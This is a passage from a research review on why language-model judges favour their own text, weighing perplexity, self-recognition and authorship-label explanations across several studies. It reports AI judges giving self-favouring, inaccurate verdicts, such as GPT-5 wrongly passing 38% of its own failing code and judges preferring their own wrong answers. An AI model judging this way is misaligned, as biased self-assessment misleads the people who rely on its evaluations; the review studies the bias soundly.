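Wataoka and colleagues proposed that language models prefer their own text because it is more predictable to them. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Eight of the models that had written answers then served as judges.

To measure self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues borrowed a standard from research on fair classification called *equal opportunity*. A hiring program meets this standard if it accepts the same share of qualified applicants from every group. Similarly, a fair judge should recognise a winning answer equally often whether or not it wrote that answer:

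$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{human picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{human picks other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 94.5% of the time when the voter preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when the voter preferred the other model's. The difference gives a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open chatbots, came next. The other five had values closer to zero, and three of those were negative.

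This measure only partly corrects for quality. Human voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so many of its losses may have been narrow. An unbiased judge could disagree with the voters on many of those losses while agreeing with them on most of the clear wins.

Wataoka and colleagues then tested the role of perplexity in four steps:

1. They calculated the perplexity of both answers under the judge, given the user's question.
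2. They subtracted one perplexity from the other and grouped the pairs by the size of the difference.
3. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer.
4. They separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not.

Of the six judges that Wataoka and colleagues could test, four (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) responded more strongly to perplexity than the human voters did. For these four, the results were similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. This is what the familiarity account predicts, and they concluded that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity".

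They had to leave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo out of this test because they couldn't obtain perplexities from either model, though one of these judges had provided their strongest evidence of self-preference. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers, so their results couldn't link perplexity to self-preference.

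One of the six judges, Oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the account poorly. Its own answers were more predictable to it than others' answers, and its verdicts depended strongly on predictability, yet its bias score was slightly negative. The nine models that disfavoured their own answers in comparisons of equally good text raise a similar problem. If their own writing is also predictable to them, either predictability must have little effect on their verdicts or something else must outweigh it.

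### What else changes with perplexity?

A link between perplexity and scores doesn't show that judges respond to perplexity, because many other properties of a text change with it. For instance, grammatical errors usually raise perplexity, and a good judge should penalise them. Perplexity also varies with topic. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Perplexity Trap* that casual conversation is more predictable than research papers, which use more specialised words.

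Length can also distort the measure. One of the OLMo-2 stories consisted only of the word "Silence". Nik Khah and Bahreini at first calculated an average negative log-probability of 6.2 for it, a perplexity of almost 500, because the model had no earlier words to predict it from. They fixed this by placing the writing prompt before each story.

Low perplexity does not guarantee fluency either. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

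What a judge has learned as fact can also affect both the perplexity and the score it assigns to a text. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will assign low perplexity to a sentence containing this error and will also mark the sentence as correct. The error causes both results, so making the sentence more or less predictable in some other way might not change the score.

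Statistical adjustment can rule out some of these alternatives. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35% higher when the answer came from a model in the judge's own family, after adjusting for measured quality, length and broad similarity of style. When they also adjusted for how predictable the judge found each answer, the figure fell to about 12%, a 61% drop on the log-odds scale.

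Predictability therefore captures much of what distinguishes a family's text, but the 61% isn't the share of the premium that predictability causes. A common cause, such as shared training data, could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Awuni and colleagues also calculated predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

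Other experiments show effects that predictability doesn't explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges prefer English answers to multiple-choice questions simply because English is more predictable to them. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style. They then measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer, so that unfamiliar phrasing around it wouldn't affect the result.

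For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in many languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in their perplexity measure could make language seem more important than it is.

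Authorship also seems to affect judges' scores independently of predictability. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable texts on two of three benchmarks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, an authorship label changed the scores of identical material.

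### Does training give judges a taste for predictable text?

If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also teach the model to reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by using the models from every training stage as judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, so no judge saw its own family's work.

The base models couldn't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They showed each judge two stories, followed by an unfinished sentence about which one was better, and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Every judge could reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. The researchers then fitted this equation:

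$$P(\text{choose } x) = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\ln \ell_x - \ln \ell_y)$$

Here $s$ is the average negative log-probability per token and $\ell$ is the story's length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers predictable stories when length is held constant.

For OLMo-2, $b$ was −0.057 for the base model and −0.069 for the final model. In an average pair, one story had a perplexity about 50% higher than the other. In such a pair, the base model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, and the final model about 2.8 points. For Zephyr, $b$ was +0.024 for the base model and +0.076 for the final model, so both leaned slightly towards the less predictable story. Only the OLMo-2 base model's value was clearly different from zero.

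Post-training thus changed the models' writing much more clearly than it changed which stories they preferred. The experiment had only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a small effect on preference. For an average pair, the preference for the predictable story could have grown by up to 2.7 points during training.

Changing the question had a much larger effect on some judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was more creative, Zephyr's instruction-tuned model chose a scrambled version over the original story 87% of the time. Scrambled text is very hard to predict, so predictability can't have been the main influence on those verdicts.

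These results come from small models judging short fiction and may not apply to larger judges or other kinds of text. The stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so they could have differed in quality as well as predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to vary predictability while keeping quality constant, but the methods that made Zephyr's stories less predictable also ruined some of them, leaving too few usable comparisons.

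### Evidence from search systems

Search systems can show a similar bias. A *dense retriever* converts a query and each document into lists of numbers, then scores how closely the lists match. Developers often build retrievers from smaller language models such as BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words. Many retrievers rank a language model's rewrite of a document above the human original, even when both have nearly the same meaning.

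Wang and colleagues attribute this to perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Rewrites made at higher temperatures had higher perplexity, and a retriever called ANCE gave them lower relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the temperature can also change the meaning of the text slightly.

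They therefore turned to an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes perplexity but affects the score in no other way. They used whether a person or a model had written the document. With only two groups, the estimated effect of perplexity is essentially a ratio:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{mean score of model text} - \text{mean score of human text}}{\text{mean perplexity of model text} - \text{mean perplexity of human text}}$$

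In an invented example, model-written documents average a perplexity of 20 and a score of 0.60, while human-written documents average 30 and 0.55. The estimated effect of perplexity on score is 0.05 divided by −10, or −0.005 per point.

This calculation attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity. The result would be the same if perplexity had no effect and the retriever instead favoured the vocabulary or sentence structure of model text. The method therefore assumes much of what it is supposed to test.

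The estimated effect also varied by retriever and dataset. Wang and colleagues found a significant effect in 10 of 18 combinations, always in favour of predictable text. On the dataset of scholarly papers, the effect was significant for only one of six retrievers.

They then used their estimates from general search queries to correct the scores. On the scholarly papers, the correction was too large. The BERT-based retriever went from a slight preference for model text to a strong preference for human text.

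Xion and Nejdl (2026) question the perplexity explanation more directly in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and relevant passages. The table shows how the preferences of one retriever, Contriever, changed on two datasets. Each figure is the difference between the ranking scores for human and model text, as a percentage of their average. A positive figure means the retriever favoured human text.

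| Dataset | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | +19.9 | −25.5 |
| NQ320K (general questions) | +17.7 | −22.6 |

Contriever favoured human text before it was trained on MS MARCO. If language-model pretraining had given it a preference for predictable text, that preference should already have appeared. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before this training, but those trained on MS MARCO consistently favoured model text.

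Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the trained retriever itself, by reattaching the part of the model that predicts words. The retriever's perplexities agreed with its relevance scores at a rate close to chance. This weakens the perplexity explanation, although retrieval training may have made the model worse at predicting words, and so made its perplexities less reliable.

### How could predictability affect a verdict?

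Researchers have proposed or implied several ways that predictability could affect a judge's verdict, even though the judge isn't given a perplexity score with the text.

Predictability could most directly affect a judge's verdict through an internal signal. As a model reads, it predicts each next token, so its internal state could record how well those predictions matched the text, and its verdict could depend on that record. The experiments with judges compare perplexities and verdicts without examining the model's internal state, so they can't show whether it uses such a signal.

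Another possibility is an overlap between the goals of training. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified retriever:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{prediction}}}{\partial d}$$

The two $L$ terms are the errors that training is meant to reduce, $d$ is the model's internal representation of the document, and $K$ is a set of positive numbers that multiply each entry. To a first approximation, a small change to $d$ that makes every token more predictable also makes the document look more relevant.

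The proof assumes that a query and a relevant document have representations that point in the same direction, and that training for retrieval leaves intact the part of the model that predicts words. It also replaces part of the model with a simpler linear function. A chat model that writes "A" or "B" doesn't calculate its verdict by matching two representations in this way, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

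Predictability could also matter because it reflects how well a judge understands the text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may cover subjects a judge handles less well, so the judge could miss its merits. Zhou and colleagues found that judges were less accurate in Swahili and Yoruba than in European languages, which fits this idea. But poor understanding might make a judge's scores less reliable without making them lower.

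Predictability may also have no effect of its own. GPT-4 began its list of blue items by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. Training that teaches a model to add such explanations might also teach it to approve of them in other answers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-4. In that case, low perplexity would be a sign that an answer follows the judge's standards rather than the reason for its score. Preference training may also connect a text's probability to the reward it receives.

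Awuni and colleagues point out that to separate these possibilities, researchers need to change predictability while keeping quality constant. Rewriting a text can damage it, so researchers could instead change the judge. They could train a model on unrelated text full of a harmless phrase, then compare its scores for the same answers before and after training. If answers containing the phrase gained more than the others, familiarity would be a likely cause.

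### Processing fluency in people

People show a comparable effect. Psychologists call how easily a person takes something in *processing fluency*. Stureborg and colleagues link their results to the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1968 argument that people come to like things simply through repeated exposure. People are also more likely to believe a statement if they have heard it before or if it is easy to read.

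Psychologists can test this without changing the words, for example by repeating a statement or printing it in a colour that stands out more clearly from the background. Most studies of perplexity and model judges compare different texts, so they can't separate the effect of familiarity as cleanly from the effects of other differences between the texts.

The usual explanation for the human effect may not apply to models either. People read awkward sentences more slowly and may notice the effort, so they can mistake easy reading for a sign that a statement is true or well written. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for an expected word as for a surprising one, so it has no obvious equivalent of this effort.

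Human raters may share a judge's bias toward fluent text, and comparing their scores with the judge's would then hide that bias. The experts in Stureborg and colleagues' data also tended to rate predictable summaries as more coherent, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether those summaries were better.

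## Do judges favour text because they recognise it as their own?

A judge might score its own text highly because it recognises the text as its own. If this *recognition account* is right, a judge should favour any text it takes for its own, including text by another model. On the familiarity account, such a mistake should make no difference, because the text's predictability raises its score.

The recognition account combines three claims:

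- Models can tell their own text from other text.
- They do this while judging, when the prompt asks only about quality.
- Taking a text for their own causes them to score it higher.

Researchers have tested whether models can recognise their own text and whether this ability affects the scores they give. They have barely tested whether judges use it when not prompted to. "Recognise", like "prefer", describes only a pattern in a model's answers and doesn't imply self-awareness.

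### Can models pick out their own text?

Panickssery and colleagues used the news summaries from their study of self-preference to test whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B recognise their own text. The articles came from two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They showed each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the one it had written. They repeated each comparison with the summaries in the opposite order.

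GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did little better than guessing. GPT-3.5 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.54 on XSum and 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2's averages were within 0.02 of one half. Llama 2 also changed its answer in 83% of XSum pairs when the order of the summaries changed. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones.

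The models were worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one at a time. GPT-4 almost always answered "no" when asked whether it had written the summary. The average probability it gave to "yes" was 4% for its own summaries, 1% for human summaries and 20% for Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "yes" for most summaries, including the human ones.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recognise their own answers to security questions, modelled on those banks use to confirm a customer's identity. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or a company, the researchers showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick its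 own.

To compare tests with different numbers of answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a hidden score and picks the highest:

$$z_{\text{other}} \sim N(0,1), \qquad z_{\text{own}} \sim N(X,1)$$

Here $N(m,1)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and $X$ measures how well a model recognises its own answer. A model with $X = 0$ is guessing. A model with $X = 1$ would pick its own answer in 76% of pairs and in 49% of sets of five.

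No model recognised its answers consistently. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both usually picked the answer by Claude 3 Opus when shown one from each. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer in about 88% of these pairs, and GPT-3.5 chose its own in only about 30%. Across the ten models, the order of preference resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the "best" answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

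On a few questions, a model did identify its own answer more than 90% of the time. These answers often had an unusual opening, a refusal or distinctive formatting.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, in equal shares. Each model then read every text and answered whether it had written it. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

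The models also tried to name each text's author from a list of all ten. They were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four models ever named themselves, and one of them, GPT-4.1, named itself every time.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often linked high-quality text to GPT and Claude. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out its own name, saying that GPT-5 "isn't released yet". Most of a model's training text dates from before its release, so that text may contain little about the model.

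### Why do the tests disagree?

A yes-or-no question measures how ready a model is to claim a text as its own, as well as how well it can tell texts apart. Suppose a model gives its own summary a 4% chance of being its own and a human summary a 1% chance. It will answer "no" to both and appear unable to recognise its own text, but it could still choose correctly if shown both summaries and asked which one it wrote.

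The result of a self-recognition test also depends on which texts the model's own is compared with. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested, and their human raters preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63%. If GPT-4 picked whichever summary it rated best, it would often pick its own. Davidson and colleagues could detect this habit of picking the best answer because they also tested weak models against strong ones, where the best answer is another model's.

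Quality probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4's success at recognising its own text, but this ability also seems to depend on the kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues mention a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which models had to identify their own ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 was right less than half the time and did worse than GPT-3.5.

Some models can therefore pick their own text out of a pair more often than chance. None of these tests fully separates this ability from a preference for the text that seems best.

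### Do judges recognise their text without being asked?

In every test described so far, the prompt raised the question of authorship. A judge is normally asked only about quality, so it could be able to recognise its own text but never use that ability.

A judge's answers about authorship could also come from its view of quality. Recognition scores would then follow preference scores even if the judge could not recognise its own text. The data from Panickssery and colleagues contain a sign of this. For each pair of summaries, they compared a model's confidence that it had written its own summary with its confidence that this summary was better. On XSum, the correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2. Llama 2 could barely recognise its own summaries, yet its answers to the two questions agreed more closely than GPT-3.5's.

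The most direct test would examine the model's internal activity. In *activation steering*, researchers find a pattern of activity linked to some behaviour, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. Ackerman and Panickssery used this method in 2024 to manipulate self-recognition in Llama 3 8B, according to *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026). If a pattern that changes a model's answers about authorship also appeared, and affected scores, when the model was asked only about quality, that would support the recognition account.

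*Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier study by Roytburg and colleagues, steered self-preference itself. The steering reduced self-preference but also reversed correct votes that judges had cast for their own answers, roughly half of them according to Mahbub and Feng. The steering may therefore have pushed judges away from their own answers in general, without isolating any signal of authorship.

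### Does training a judge to recognise its text change its preferences?

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes self-preference by improving models' ability to recognise their own text and checking whether their self-preference rose too. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, that is, trained the finished models further on a narrow task. Each example contained an article and two summaries, and the model learned to give the number of the summary it had written. They kept 500 articles for testing.

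They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows GPT-3.5's results after training and testing on CNN/DailyMail. Each figure is the average probability it gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Training task | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.59 | 0.49 |
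| Recognition, 500 examples | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Readability | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Number of vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Self-preference rose and fell with recognition. Training GPT-3.5 on 500 CNN/DailyMail examples also raised its scores on the other collection, XSum, from 0.54 to 0.76 for recognition and from 0.58 to 0.79 for preference. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the two scores for all their models, and the points lay near a straight line.

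Judges gave the fine-tuned models' new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, so fine-tuning seems to have made the summaries slightly worse, if anything. This is evidence against an alternative explanation the paper considers, that fine-tuning improved the summaries, giving the models good reason to prefer them and also making them easier to recognise.

Panickssery and colleagues included the unrelated tasks to show that fine-tuning in general doesn't create the link between the two scores. They count the results as support because the points lie on the same line. But the results also suggest another explanation, since learning to pick the longer summary taught GPT-3.5 nothing about authorship and still lowered both scores to less than 0.2.

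The prompts for all these tasks were almost identical, and the answer to each was "1" or "2". After training on length, GPT-3.5 may have kept picking the longer summary whatever the question. If its own summaries were usually shorter, its recognition and preference scores would fall together. Likewise, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when the question changes from authorship to preference. The two scores would then match even if recognition did not cause the preference.

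The Llama 2 results are also less clear than they appear in the paper's summary. Panickssery and colleagues report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but in their detailed results, Llama 2's average recognition score after this training was between 0.45 and 0.79. Its highest score in any run, 0.95, came after training it to answer "1" every time, even though a model that always answers "1" should score 0.5 when averaged over both orders.

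In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could support the causal claim but not fully validate it. Their example was a model that recognises its own text by how wordy it is. If training the model to notice wordiness raised both its self-recognition and self-preference scores, wordiness would be part of how recognition works rather than a rival explanation. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any feature of a model's style could count as a cue.

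Fine-tuning also can't show how much recognition matters in an ordinary judge. It made GPT-3.5 much better at recognising its own text. Even if that changed the model's preferences, self-preference in judges that weren't fine-tuned this way could have another cause.

### Does disguising a judge's text reduce self-preference?

Mahbub and Feng instead tried to make a judge's own text harder for it to recognise. They gave models long passages with multiple-choice questions, and each model chose an option and explained its choice. Judges then compared their own answers with other models'. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

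In a separate prompt, the judges were asked which answer they had written. They were more likely to vote for a wrong answer if they identified it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. But recognition may not have caused those votes, since a judge that still evaluates its wrong answer as correct could both vote for it and identify it as its own.

Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to identify the answer as theirs and more likely to vote for the correct one. The table gives the results for four judges from a follow-up test.

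| Judge | Identified own answer, before → after | Chose the correct answer over its own wrong one, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

The synonyms do not seem to have made the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng paid 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, and found no difference in quality. Models that had written neither answer also reacted less to the change than the judge that had written the changed answer.

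These checks make damage to the text an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that recognition is the right one. The familiarity account predicts the same result, because replacing a judge's own words should raise the text's perplexity more for that judge than for others. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of replacing words from methods that detect a model's text by measuring how small changes affect its perplexity.

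The sizes of the changes also don't fully fit the recognition account. Mistral Small rarely identified its own answers even before the change, and its recognition fell by only about one point. Yet its accuracy rose by almost seven points, the largest gain of the four.

A test on computer code gave a similar result. Another model rewrote the judge's code in a different style without changing what the code did. After this rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in comparing its own faulty code with GPT-3.5's correct code rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. The sample for this pairing was probably small.

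Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and self-preference rose. They suggest that, with no difference in style left, the judge relied on which answer it agreed with.

This result also matters for the earlier correlation. When both texts are in the judge's own words, the judge can't use style to identify the one it wrote. If it picks the one it agrees with, its answer about authorship depends partly on which text it thinks is true, so that answer will naturally match its vote for the better text.

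To separate style from agreement, Mahbub and Feng paired the competitor's option with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's option with an explanation written by the competitor. The three stronger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when they had written its explanation, so their own way of explaining influenced them even when it supported an option they had originally rejected. The two weaker judges shifted in the opposite direction and tended to prefer the competitor's reasoning.

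### Recognition, predictability and length compared

Pombal and colleagues examined recognition, predictability and length in the same set of judgements. Their judges checked one requirement at a time and marked it as met or not met. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the requirements were tests that the code should pass. The researchers already knew which tests each program had failed, so they could count how often a judge wrongly marked a failure as a pass:

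$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong passes as a share of the judge's own failures}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}$$

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failing code and an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failing code, a ratio of about 20. A ratio of 1 would mean that it wrongly passed both at the same rate.

The tests of recognition and predictability covered nine openly available models, but not GPT-5. These judges also classified each output as their own or not. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't, so they were harsher on their own unrecognised code than on code by unrelated models.

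Predictability explained less, since the ratio was still 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61) among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. If judges simply favoured predictable text, they should have treated their own and other models' outputs alike within this group. However, outputs in the same quarter can still differ in perplexity, and the judges' own may have been the most predictable. Judges' own outputs rarely fell in the other quarters, so the ratios there are unreliable.

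The LiveCodeBench ratio was also higher for longer outputs. Across all 12 judges in the study, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer code is harder to check. These figures include GPT-5, whose ratio is extreme, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for recognition.

The gap between recognised and unrecognised outputs was much smaller on the other two benchmarks:

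| Benchmark | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On IFEval, the confidence intervals overlap. On HealthBench, judges scored the outputs they recognised as their own no more leniently than unrelated models' outputs, but they scored the ones they didn't recognise more harshly.

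Even the LiveCodeBench result has an explanation other than recognition. Bai and colleagues found that models tend to decide authorship by how good a text seems. If judges claim code as their own because it looks correct, they will also tend to mark it as passing its tests. The split could also reflect differences between judges, since judges that claim code more readily will have more of their outputs in the recognised group.

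A stronger test would look at other models' code that a judge wrongly identifies as its own. If taking code for its own makes a judge lenient, it should be lenient towards this code too. Pombal and colleagues report the split only for the judges' own outputs.

### Judging selections that contain no prose

Most experiments can't separate authorship from style because each model writes its own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by having models choose from existing sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, saw the same 200 one-sentence story elements, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times.

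The resulting 300 selections contained none of the models' own wording, but a simple program could still often identify their source. It guessed the source of each selection from the five most similar selections and was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the first experiment, the same ten models scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing its source. They rated its originality, its coherence, how much its elements depended on one another, and whether the story seemed worth telling. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

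After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything similar scores, which can make a judge seem to favour its own work if other judges rate that work poorly. Without these two, the average was 0.003 points.

Leaving out two judges could affect the result, so the researchers also analysed all ten and allowed the effect to differ between judges. The average was still 0.18, but the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The experiment therefore found no reliable self-preference on average, though it couldn't rule out a moderate one.

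This result is consistent with the recognition account, because the traces that a program found may have been too faint for the judges to notice. The researchers didn't ask the judges whether they recognised their own selections. They argue that the result counts against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should seem familiar to it. But they didn't measure how predictable the judges found the selections, and every selection used sentences from the same pool.

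### What happens when a label names the author?

In the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They then showed the judge each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. They repeated every evaluation three times. The table gives the average scores.

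| Label | Judge made the selection | Another model made it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your own selection" | 4.92 | 4.91 |
| "Another language model" | 4.50 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The true source made almost no difference. Much of that was guaranteed because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own earlier scores, so it is not further evidence against self-preference when the source is hidden.

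All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 points for "own" and took off 0.34 for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly rewarded the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only penalised the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less for work labelled as its own.

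The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written. They first had Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrite all the proposals in a uniform style. Compared with the "other" label, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. But it lowered feasibility by 0.12 and made no clear difference to expected effectiveness.

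Panickssery and colleagues had earlier labelled summaries with the names of models. When GPT-4 compared correctly labelled XSum summaries, it gave its own an average probability of 0.73. Swapping the labels lowered this to 0.32, so GPT-4 now favoured the other summary, which carried its name. GPT-3.5 also reversed its preference, from 0.61 to 0.46. But on CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's average only from 0.94 to 0.89, and it hardly affected Llama 2 on either collection.

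A model's name also carries a reputation. GPT-4 might favour summaries labelled "GPT-4" because its training data describe GPT-4 as a strong model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised the scores given by judges from several companies. The labels "your own selection" and "another language model" avoid this problem because they name no model.

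These experiments give the clearest evidence for part of the recognition account. What a judge is told about a text's author can change the score it gives, even when the text stays the same. The experiments don't show that judges work out the author without being told.

### Hidden and declared authorship

When authorship is hidden, recognition probably has the least influence on a judge that scores one text at a time. Models are poor at identifying their own work in this setting, and Bai and colleagues found that models did worse with 500 words than with 100. These studies didn't include texts as long as a scientific paper, which might contain more clues to authorship.

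Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they scored each one separately. They suggest that seeing both outputs makes it easier for a judge to recognise its own. But when a judge has to pick one, a slight preference of any kind can also decide its choice.

After names are removed, a text may still contain the judge's own style and opinions, and either could influence its verdict. Mahbub and Feng couldn't remove the opinions by paraphrasing. Even if the text were completely disguised, a judge could still favour conclusions that match its own.

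Recognition also explains the family premium poorly. For it to work, judges would have to mistake a sibling model's text for their own more often than they mistake an unrelated model's. But GPT-4 was no worse at telling its summaries from GPT-3.5's than from Llama 2's.

When a text's authorship is declared, a judge doesn't need to recognise the text as its own. Authorship can also be clear without a label, for instance when a model evaluates a draft it wrote earlier in the same conversation. The label experiments suggest that such a model would rate its draft too highly. However, Guey and Bougault found no sign of this when models judged corrections to their own drafts, so the effect may depend on the task.

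Developers can reduce the risk by having the model evaluate its draft in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it. In scientific papers, a statement that the authors used AI is a different kind of label, because it can disclose that a model helped without identifying that model as the reviewer's own.

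## Do models share a preference for model-written text?

According to the *shared-taste account*, models favour one another's text as well as their own because training gives them common habits of style and common beliefs. Developers pretrain their models on much of the same web text, some of which now comes from other models. They also train models directly on other models' outputs and reward similar behaviour in post-training. Self-recognition, by contrast, would explain only why a judge favours its own text.

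Each of these causes should produce a different pattern of preferences. If overlapping pretraining data were responsible, nearly every model should favour nearly every other model's text. Training on another model's outputs should make the two models favour each other's text. A developer's own post-training methods should make its models favour one another's text over text from other developers' models.

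### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method for studying hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They gave a model two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, without saying who wrote which. Five models served as both writers and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

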